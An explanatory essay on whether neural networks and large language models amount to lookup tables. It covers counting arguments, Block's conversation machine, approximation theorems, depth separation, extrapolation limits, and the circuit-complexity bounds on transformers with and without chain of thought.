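# What neural networks can and cannot do, and whether they are more than lookup tables

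## What it would mean for a neural network to be a lookup table

An artificial neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the system does well on a set of examples, called the training data. Such networks recognise images, forecast weather, predict the shapes of proteins and write the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A lookup table is much simpler. It stores one entry for each input and returns that entry without computing anything else. The printed tables of logarithms that engineers used before electronic calculators are an example. Some critics and researchers describe neural networks, especially large language models, as enormous lookup tables whose entries come from the training data. If this is literally true, a network is useful only where somebody has already supplied the answer. But people use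 the phrase "lookup table" to make several different claims, and the evidence has different implications for each.

### Networks, training and language models

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum (a common one replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The largest version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024).

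Training begins with random parameters. A program runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For each parameter θ, it then calculates how fast the loss L would change if θ changed slightly, and replaces θ with θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where η is a small step size. This moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many times. Each example makes small changes to many parameters, which other examples also change, and the procedure never stores an example in a slot of its own.

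Training can result in memorisation, where the network reproduces particular training examples rather than what they have in common, or in generalisation, where it gives correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data. The loss on the training examples does not distinguish the two, since a network can bring it close to zero either by memorising every answer or by finding the rule behind the answers.

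A language model is a network that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. To produce a passage, the surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. Current language models are mostly transformers, in which each position in the text draws on information from others through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the numbers that represent "it" take in information from "class". A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. Developers then train it further on sample dialogues and human ratings of its replies to make a usable assistant. Many models also write intermediate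 text, called a chain of thought, and read it back before they answer. This lets a model use the result of one forward pass in the next, much as a person uses scrap paper.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a system trained to predict the next token can do nothing else. The argument mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. A model that reliably continues "4821 plus 977 equals" with the right digits must obtain the sum somehow, but the objective doesn't specify how. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, goes further and writes that the result of training is "not a table of canned completions" but an approximation to the distribution of language given its context. This fairly describes the function that a language model computes,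 but doesn't identify the steps by which the parameters compute it.

### Four claims under one name

Addition is a convenient case for separating the claims, because everyone knows what a general method for it looks like.

A neural network that was literally a lookup table would store one answer for each input. It could return 89 for 52 + 37 only if it had an entry for that sum. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12.

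A looser claim is that the network returns the stored answer of the nearest example, which gives it an output even for inputs that are not stored. If 52 + 37 = 89 is stored and the question is 53 + 37, it returns 89 again, which is one less than the correct answer. A refined version blends the answers of several neighbours, which statisticians call interpolation. A near neighbour may be enough for judging whether a photograph shows a cat, but it usually fails for exact arithmetic.

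Another claim is that the network is a large store of small, shallow procedures, each of which works for a limited class of inputs. One might compute the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two numbers, while another estimates the size of the total. A collection like this gets many unseen sums right. It fails when no procedure applies, or when the procedures would have to be combined over too many steps, as when a carry runs through a dozen digits. Some researchers who study the internals of language models suspect that much of the models' ability has this form.

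All of these differ from a single procedure that covers every case: add the rightmost digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and repeat in the next column to the left. A network that had learned this procedure would correctly add numbers it had never seen, and any errors would come from running out of room or from slips in carrying out the steps, not from unfamiliar numbers.

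A real network may act as a lookup table for some tasks and not for others. No procedure derives the capital of Bolivia from the name of the country, so a system that answers such questions must have stored the answers, even if it is also good at addition. Yetman argues that language models often do more than retrieve, but grants that their behaviour sometimes does come from table look-up. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each ability depends on lookup than to ask about the network as a whole.

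### The counting argument

The best-known objection to the lookup-table view is that the table would be too large to fit in the network. There are 10¹⁰ strings of ten digits, so a literal table of the sums of all pairs needs 10²⁰ entries. Each eleven-digit entry takes about 37 bits, so the whole table takes nearly 4 × 10²¹ bits. The 70 billion parameters of Llama 2, at 16 bits each, total about 10¹² bits, which is too few by a factor of about three billion.

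The problem is worse for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the psychologist George Miller and colleagues once estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which contain at most 2 × 10¹² strings of 20 tokens, so nearly every sentence of that length that a person could write is missing from the training data.

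These numbers are not enough to prove the point, because a partial table might do well on the questions that people actually ask. We must also show that the network is right across the whole range of questions, which a random sample can establish. Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), compares this to throwing darts blindly at a black board with one red region. The share of darts that land in the red soon shows how large the region is. If a system can answer fewer than half of all possible questions of some kind, the chance that it gets more than three-quarters right is below about 1 in 500 on a random sample of 100, and below about 1 in 10²⁷ on a sample of 1,000. A modest test is therefore enough, provided that its questions are drawn at random from the full range and not copied from the internet.

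Where that premise holds, the literal claim is false, but the other claims could still be true because none of them requires an entry for every input. A nearest-example store needs only as many entries as there were training examples, or fewer if it merges similar ones. A small procedure takes up even less space, as the computer scientist Hector Levesque showed in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) with two imaginary instruction books for a person who cannot add.

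Levesque describes two books for adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader follows the numbers down to an entry and copies out the total. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10¹⁰⁰, a generous estimate. If the book were cut down to 10²⁰ entries, the chance that it covered a random question would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 grid of single-digit sums and four short procedures for looking up two digits in the grid, adding one digit to a running total, adding a column of twenty digits in this way, and working through the columns from right to left, carrying as needed. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody tells them that this is what they are doing.

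Book B also contains a lookup table, the grid of a hundred entries. A small table inside a network therefore does not make the whole network a lookup table.

The claim that a network "is just a lookup table" can also be true but uninformative because, as Yetman notes, any function on finitely many inputs can in principle be written as a table. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so a table listing every possible input with the resulting probabilities would be exactly equivalent to the model. The same is true of a pocket calculator, so equivalence to some table doesn't distinguish a language model from any other system with finitely many inputs. The remaining dispute is about how much storage the network uses, what steps lead from input to output, and what happens on inputs that were not in the training data.

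### Block's conversing machine

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), long before there were language models. He considered the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The strings of sentences that two parties could type in an hour are huge in number but finite. Block imagined a very large team picking out the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by working out what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and recording them on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

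The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that no test of behaviour alone can define intelligence, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. According to Shieber, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched the same idea in 1956.

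Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build. If an hour of conversation contains a hundred sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones (an admittedly arbitrary guess), the tape would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

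Levesque answers that "sufficiently large" here means impossibly large for all but very short tests, and Shieber, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculates how short. By a deliberately low estimate, speech at 200 words a minute carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store of N bits can therefore cover roughly log₂ N ÷ 17 seconds of conversation. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube whose side is the Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres), could cover 36.6 seconds. Making its radius ten times greater would add 0.6 seconds. If signals have to cross the store at the speed of light, the limit drops to 26.9 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

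I doubt either side needs to give up its position. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues that a real system that passes a long test cannot work that way. His argument is the one that matters for networks running on actual hardware, and it rules out a literal lookup table.

Block's paper also contains a more modest suggestion, which the arithmetic does not affect. He remarks that most people are distracted and repetitive in conversation, and that a machine that had only to match them might combine a fairly small number of stored exchanges with a bag of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program of some two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. This is close to the store of shallow procedures, and language models revive this version of the worry. In their 2024 paper, Millière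 and Buckner propose to treat Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the deflationary explanation that evidence must rule out. By 2026 they regard the literal form as ruled out, because models reproduce some training passages word for word but can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that is absent from the training data. They add that a more careful sceptic will say that models succeed only on cases sufficiently like their training examples.

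### Success on similar tasks only

In a short, unfinished note, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (April 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham summarises this position as the claim that a language model can do a task if and only if its training data contains "sufficiently similar tasks". He derives the claim from the premises that language models have more training data than people and generalise worse. His example compares chess with "chmess", which is chess with altered rules. A person who plays chess well should be only somewhat worse at chmess, but on this theory a language model should be far worse.

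Cunningham's theory allows that a model can do a rare task if the task breaks up into common ones, so despite its title, the theory is not about a literal table. For example, the request "multiply 132 and 832 and tell me the capital of Bolivia" is rare, but each half is common. A system that splits a request, handles the parts and joins the results is doing computation that a table with one entry per input does not do.

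We can't test the theory unless we define "sufficiently similar". Without a definition, a defender can call chmess similar to chess if a model plays it well and too different if it plays badly, so no result could count against the theory. We have to choose a measure of similarity before seeing the results, and what the theory claims depends on that measure. If similarity means shared wording, a sum of two new ten-digit numbers may be unlike anything in the training data, and success on a random sample of such sums refutes the "only if". If two tasks instead count as similar whenever one procedure solves both, all sums are alike, and a network that had learned to add would confirm the theory, even though the lookup-table view denies that networks learn general procedures. We also have to define "common parts" in advance, because almost any computation can be divided into familiar steps if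 the steps are small enough. Long multiplication, for example, consists entirely of one-digit products and sums.

Cunningham also makes a weaker claim, that the rarity of a task, relative to its difficulty, should predict a model's success better than it predicts a person's. This is easier to test because it requires only a ranking of tasks by rarity, not a threshold of similarity. One could rate many tasks for difficulty and for frequency in a known body of text, then compare how models and people perform on them. But developers seldom publish their training data, so for the leading models the ranking would rest on estimates. Cunningham's explanation of why models do worse on tasks that take people longer is harder to assess. He reasons that long tasks have more parts and so are more likely to contain a rare one. But a constant chance of error at every step, familiar or not, would also make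 models fail more often at long tasks.

### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Theorems can establish what a network of a given design could compute with some setting of its parameters, but not whether training finds that setting. Measurements of storage give an upper limit on how much a network can have memorised. Researchers who train small networks on data they made themselves know exactly which inputs are new, but a small network with one task may be a poor guide to a large one with many. Inspecting the internal mechanism gives the most direct evidence of how a network produces an answer, but it has to include interventions, because information can be present in a network without affecting the output, and only changing it reveals whether it does. Comparisons across model sizes show when an ability appears, but either better procedures or more storage could explain it. Altered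 versions of familiar problems can expose a memorised answer, but behaviour alone rarely identifies the method. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches a school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, she may have tried every road, or she may follow a rule of thumb about right turns. Failure is ambiguous too, since a driver with a perfect map still arrives late if the roads are closed. A network that solves a problem nobody had solved can't have retrieved a finished solution, provided that none was in the training data. Its solution may still be a new combination of known techniques, and whether that counts as a "similar task" again depends on a measure chosen in advance.

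## Which functions a network can represent, and at what size

The expressivity of a network design is the range of functions it could compute with some setting of its parameters. A function here is any rule that assigns an output to each input, such as a sum to a pair of numbers or a label to a photograph. Training cannot make a network compute a function outside this range, so the outer limits of its abilities are a mathematical question.

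### The universal approximation theorem

The simplest network in this theory has one hidden layer, a row of n units between the input and the output. If x is a list of d input numbers, the network computes

f_n(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_nφ(a_n·x + b_n)

where φ is the activation, the fixed function that every unit applies. Each a_k is a list of d weights, and each b_k and c_k is a single number.

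If φ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε above zero, there is some n and a setting of the parameters that keeps f_n(x) within ε of f(x) at every point of the region. George Cybenko proved this for S-shaped activations in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989), and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White independently reached a similar result the same year. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) extended it to non-polynomial activations in general. Polynomials have to be excluded because adding them together never raises their degree. For example, if every unit squares its input, the output is a quadratic no matter how many units there are.

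A network with a continuous activation has no jumps, so it can't stay close to a function that jumps. The theorem puts no limit on n and covers only the chosen region.

### A proof that builds a table

With one input, the proof is short. It uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, whose activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Three of them make a triangular bump:

B(x) = [ReLU(x − c + h) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − h)] / h

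This function is zero up to c − h, rises in a straight line to 1 at c, then falls back to zero at c + h and stays there.

A network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 using eleven bumps centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with h = 0.1. It multiplies each bump by the value of x² at its centre (0, 0.01, 0.04, …, 1) and adds the results. At x = 0.34, only the bumps at 0.3 and 0.4 are above zero, with heights 0.6 and 0.4, so the output is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.118. The true value is 0.1156, and the error never exceeds 0.0025 between 0 and 1. The network needs only 13 ReLUs, because neighbouring bumps share corners and each corner takes one unit. *Sharp Representation Theorems for ReLU Networks with Precise Dependence on Depth* (2020) gives a similar count of 4k + 1 units in one layer for 2k triangles side by side.

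The same method works for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded interval, because h can be made small enough that f changes by less than ε over any distance h. The output at x is a weighted average of two stored values, both within ε of f(x), so the output is also within ε of f(x).

This network is a short lookup table of squares. The bump heights are its entries, and the network blends the entries for the two grid points nearest to the input, as engineers did with printed logarithm tables when a number fell between two rows. If we replace the triangles with flat-topped steps, the network returns the entry for the nearest grid point without blending.

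The universal approximation theorem therefore can't show that networks are more than tables, because tables with enough entries have the same property. It doesn't show that networks are tables either, since different parameters may compute the same function in another way. To find a difference between the two, we have to compare how large each must be to represent the same function.

### The curse of dimensionality

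Suppose f never changes by more than the distance its input moves, and we want an error of about ε. A grid with spacing ε has 1/ε points along each axis, so a grid over d inputs needs about (1/ε)^d bumps. For ε = 0.1, this means 10 bumps with one input, 100 with two and ten billion with ten. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need 10⁷⁸⁴ bumps. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

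Arranging the units more cleverly doesn't remove the problem. *Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) reviews the result for functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order m stay within a fixed bound. To approximate any such function to within an error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d/m) units, and no reasonable method does better. Smoother functions need fewer units, so a function of ten variables with m = 10 needs only about 1/ε. But for any fixed m, the number of units grows exponentially with d.

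So if all we know about a function is how smooth it is, a network has no great advantage over a table. The network can be much smaller than the table only when the function has further structure that the network can use.

### Barron's theorem

The statistician Andrew Barron found one such kind of structure. A Fourier representation writes f as a sum of waves, where f̂(ω) gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, defines

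C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

which is large when f contains strong, rapid oscillations. He proves that some network with n S-shaped units in one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at most

(2rC_f)² / n

on a ball of radius r. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. If rC_f = 5, the bound is 100/n, so 10,000 units are enough for a mean squared error of 0.01, whether there are three inputs or three thousand. The proof treats f as an average over an infinite population of possible units and draws n of them at random. The margin of error of an opinion poll behaves in the same way, since it depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

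Barron also proves a limit on methods that add up n functions chosen in advance and adjust only how much of each to use. For functions with bounded C_f, no such method can guarantee a squared error below the order of (1/n)^(2/d). The limit applies to the grid of bumps, because its centres and widths are the same for every target. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, guaranteeing a squared error of 0.01 would take 10¹⁰⁰ bumps. A network avoids this limit because it also adjusts the weights inside its units, fitting its building blocks to the target. For this class of functions, a network can therefore be far smaller than any table on a fixed grid.

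But C_f may itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs d, in which case n must too. Barron lists many functions for which C_f grows only in proportion to d or its square root, but smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this. The bound also limits only the average error, so it allows large errors in small regions.

### Functions made of simple parts

Many useful functions combine a few inputs at a time. Poggio and colleagues consider a function of eight variables with the form

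f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

in which each of the seven parts takes only two inputs. A deep network, meaning one with many layers, can have a small group of units for each part. It then needs on the order of (d − 1)ε^(−2/m) units, and the exponent no longer contains d. For eight variables, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 7 × 100 = 700 units, apart from constants. The general bound for one hidden layer gives 10⁸.

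Seven tables with a hundred entries each can replace one table with a hundred million entries. Levesque's pamphlet for adding numbers was small for the same reason.

Errors build up along a chain of parts. If L parts each have error ε, and each magnifies differences in its input by at most a factor K, the total error is at most L·K^(L−1)·ε. For ten parts, this is 10ε if K = 1 and 5,120ε if K = 2. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a preprint that lists GPT-5 as a co-author, gives this standard bound.

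The parts must also be well behaved, in addition to having few inputs. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (2022) shows why with a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. By this theorem, every continuous function of many variables is a combination of additions and functions of a single variable. If few inputs per part were enough, no continuous function would suffer from the curse of dimensionality. But Kolmogorov's one-variable functions have a fractal structure, so approximating them takes a large network.

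Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has a suitable form. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. For inputs of a given length, one can unroll a program for such a function into a moderately sized Boolean circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. Each gate has only a few inputs, and a few network units can compute it. For example, when x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate because it equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

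It follows that for any practical algorithm and any fixed input length, some network of moderate size can carry out the algorithm. This includes ten-digit addition, whose full table was far too large for Llama 2 to store. So in principle, a network can be much more than a table. But longer inputs need larger circuits, so the result doesn't provide a single network that works for every input length.

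### What depth adds

The comparison between 700 units and 10⁸ has a gap. The larger figure is a bound for all functions of a given smoothness, and some functions made of simple parts are easy for one hidden layer too (a plain sum of eight numbers is an example). To show that depth is sometimes necessary, we need a particular function that defeats every shallow network of reasonable size. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, constructs one from the tent function:

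T(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and 2(1 − x) for x from ½ to 1

Three ReLUs in two layers compute the tent map, T(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)). As x goes from 0 to 1, its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. T(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 while x goes from 0 to ½, and again while x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding the output back in therefore produces a complete tent on each half, so T(T(x)) has four pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, and k applications give 2^k.

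A network of 2k layers, with at most two units in each, computes the result exactly. With k = 20, it has 60 units in 40 layers, and its graph has 1,048,576 linear pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,048,575 ReLUs to match it exactly, because each ReLU adds at most one corner to the graph. The deep network needs far fewer units because composing piecewise linear functions can multiply their numbers of pieces, while adding the functions gives at most the sum of those numbers.

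A network with one hidden layer needs many units to copy the deep network's function even roughly. Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, which the deep network classifies without error. A graph with t straight pieces crosses the height ½ fewer than 2t times, and the predicted label changes only at these crossings. If t is small compared with 2^k, long runs of neighbouring points therefore get the same label, which is wrong for at least a third of the points in each run. For k = 20, his argument implies that a network with one hidden layer and fewer than about 131,000 ReLUs misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

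Storing examples doesn't help on this problem either. Adjacent points have opposite labels, so a table that answers for a missing point with its neighbour's label is always wrong. The table therefore needs all 2^k entries, while applying the tent k times needs only one small network and a counter.

This function is artificial, and Telgarsky notes that his result covers only a special family, but depth can matter for other functions too. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), he extends the construction to other functions with a single peak. Poggio describes a result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that some functions of d variables need exponentially many units with two layers but only a moderate number with three.

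### Why existence is not enough

The positive results so far show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network adds correctly, but it also guarantees that another gives the right sum for every pair in the training data and wrong answers for all other pairs. These results therefore don't explain why training so often finds weights that work on new inputs.

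Sometimes no practical method can find the right setting from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and co-authors that assumes one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, no efficient learning method can learn every circuit of moderate size from examples of inputs and outputs. So a modest network could represent some functions perfectly even though no efficient method could train it to compute them from examples.

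This result is about the worst case. Danhofer and colleagues list several families of functions that efficient methods can learn, including some in which simple patterns lead step by step to complicated ones. They also point out that learning becomes much easier if the training data include the output of every part of the function, because the learner then only has to learn each part separately.

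*Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) points out how much networks that repeat the tent function depend on their exact weights. If the two slopes are 1 and −1 instead of 2 and −2, the tent reaches only ½, and applying it again changes nothing. The graph then has two pieces however deep the network is. The fact that a deep network can represent a million pieces is no reason to expect a trained one to have them.

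Impossibility results also apply to trained networks. If no choice of weights lets a small shallow network fit the alternating points, training can't find one, however much data it uses.

### Outside the training range

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the bounded region. In the network of eleven bumps, every bump is zero above 1.1, so the output for x = 2 is 0 when it should be 4. Other ReLU networks can give different outputs there, but none can stay close to x² as x keeps growing, because the graph of a finite network has finitely many corners and is a straight line beyond the last one.

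Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the graph usually straightens out almost immediately outside the training data. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction from the origin, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and very small training steps. Suppose that a network has learned x² between −1 and 1 and continues with the slope that x² has at the edge. Beyond x = 1 it then follows 2x − 1, which gives 9 at x = 5, where the true value is 25, and 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

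Xu and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They trained them on 20,000 examples of simple functions of one, two or eight variables, with inputs no larger than 0.5 or 1, and tested them on ranges that extended to 2, 5 or 10. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they also tracked the network's outputs along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training range. A straight line fitted the outputs with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) in more than 96 per cent of cases.

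Networks did extrapolate successfully under certain conditions, such as when the target was linear and the training data covered every direction from the origin. If the researchers held one input constant during training, or allowed only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so that some combinations of features are missing. In the idealised setting, 2d well-chosen examples are enough for a network to learn a linear function of d variables and give the right output for every input. With 32 variables, that is 64 examples. A lookup table that returned the answer for the nearest of those examples would be wrong almost everywhere.

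Networks could also extrapolate successfully when their activation function resembled the target function. For example, networks whose units squared their inputs could extrapolate a quadratic function, but only with two layers, because four layers produce polynomials of a higher degree.

The researchers could also build the non-linear step into the design. A standard method for finding the shortest route on a road map repeatedly adds the length of a road to the best distance so far and keeps the smallest total. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, on maps with 20 to 40 points and tested them on maps with 50 to 70. Networks with a built-in step for taking the minimum extrapolated well, since the trained parts only had to learn addition. Networks that summed the incoming information did not. A network that predicted the motion of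 bodies under gravity also extrapolated better to unfamiliar masses and distances when the researchers supplied the gravitational term as an input. The term added no new information, but it meant the network only had to learn linear steps.

A network that fails outside its training range isn't necessarily a lookup table. If it was trained on x² and continues the curve as a straight line, it is computing outputs it never stored, but with the wrong rule. The success on shortest paths came partly from people building the minimum operation into the network's design.

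These findings don't transfer directly to language models. The theorem concerns plain ReLU networks whose inputs are quantities, while a language model receives a number as a string of tokens. A number ten times larger than any in training is then a slightly longer string of familiar digits, rather than a point ten times further along an axis. Whether a transformer can handle it depends on what its layers can do with longer sequences.

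## What transformers can compute in one pass and with written steps

A transformer sends every input through the same number of layers, however long the input is. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they grow, so theorists have used them to look for the limits of a single forward pass, with Boolean circuits as their main tool.

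### Circuits of fixed depth

The size of a Boolean circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many operations must happen in sequence. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results that connect such families to transformers. The two classes that matter most are AC⁰ and TC⁰. In both, the depth stays the same for every n, and the size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, and an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

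Addition is in AC⁰, although the school method works through the columns one at a time. In 3,647 + 1,358, the rightmost column adds up to 15 and produces a carry. The next two columns each add up to 9, so they pass on any carry they receive, and the leftmost column gets a carry too. A circuit can work out whether a column receives a carry by checking whether some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on. It can do this for all columns at the same time, so its depth doesn't grow with the number of digits.

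The parity of a bit string is whether its number of ones is odd or even. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC⁰. It is in TC⁰, because a majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether a string has at least k ones. The number of ones is odd if, for some odd k, the string has at least k ones but not at least k + 1. The string 101101 has at least four ones but not at least five, so no odd k qualifies and the number is even. For 128 bits, 128 such tests are enough, while a lookup table would need 2¹²⁸ entries, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

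### From layers to circuits

In each layer of a transformer, every position i computes three lists of numbers, called a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Attention compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and takes a weighted average of the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) and sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. Each layer has several such mechanisms, called attention heads. A small ReLU network then processes the result at each position separately.

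A circuit can carry out all of these operations. It needs only a fixed number of levels of gates to multiply two short numbers, approximate an exponential, add n terms or divide. If one layer needs depth c, L layers need depth cL, and the input length affects only the number of gates.

The gates the circuit needs depend on the transformer's precision, the number of bits in each number it computes. With a fixed number of bits, a head can't attend evenly to inputs of every length n, because the weight 1/n eventually becomes too small to represent. These transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, so none of them computes parity at every length. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the transformer can represent counts up to n, and the limit rises to TC⁰. Both are upper limits, and a transformer of fixed width may be able to compute much less.

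### Two problems worked by hand

A transformer that writes a chain of thought can compute parity in a different way. For 101101, it writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0

Each new parity is 1 if either the previous parity or the next bit is 1, but not both. A table with four entries covers every step, so that table and a rule for reusing it can replace 2ⁿ stored answers, much as in Levesque's pamphlet for addition.

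The second problem starts with five objects in a row, A B C D E, and two moves. R carries the first object to the end, and S swaps the first two. The list R, S, R, S gives

A B C D E → B C D E A → C B D E A → B D E A C → D B E A C

The list S, S, R, R contains each move twice but ends in C D E A B. Counting solved parity, but it can't solve this problem because the order of the moves matters. Writing down the arrangement after each move does solve it. Five objects have 120 arrangements, and there are two possible moves from each, so a table with 240 entries covers every possible step for lists of any length.

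A circuit can also combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,024 moves. The class NC¹ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when each gate takes only a few inputs and the depth grows like log n. It includes all of TC⁰. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) relies on David Barrington's theorem that composing permutations of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that every other problem in the class translates into it. So if fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could compose lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

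Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem that a computer can solve efficiently (in polynomial time). So for transformers with logarithmic precision, the claim that one pass cannot compose long lists of permutations depends on the two classes being different. At constant precision, the claim is proved, because parity is a special case of composition in which each 1 stands for the move S and each 0 for no move.

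### What written steps add

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems about chain of thought. In the table, softmax attention is the weighted average defined above. Average-hard attention is an idealisation that divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

| Written steps | Attention and precision | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax, constant | Only problems in AC⁰ |
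| About log n | Softmax, about log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Average-hard, about log n bits | Every linear-time problem, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of n | Average-hard, about log n bits | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Softmax, about log n bits | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Writing logarithmically many steps does not raise the upper bounds on what a transformer can compute, because there are so few texts that short. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only n texts of log₂ n tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and use the one in which each token is what the transformer would have produced after the preceding tokens.

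Longer chains let the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer adds up the earlier movements to get the head's current position. It then uses attention to find the last step at which the head was there, and the token for that step shows which symbol is now at that position.

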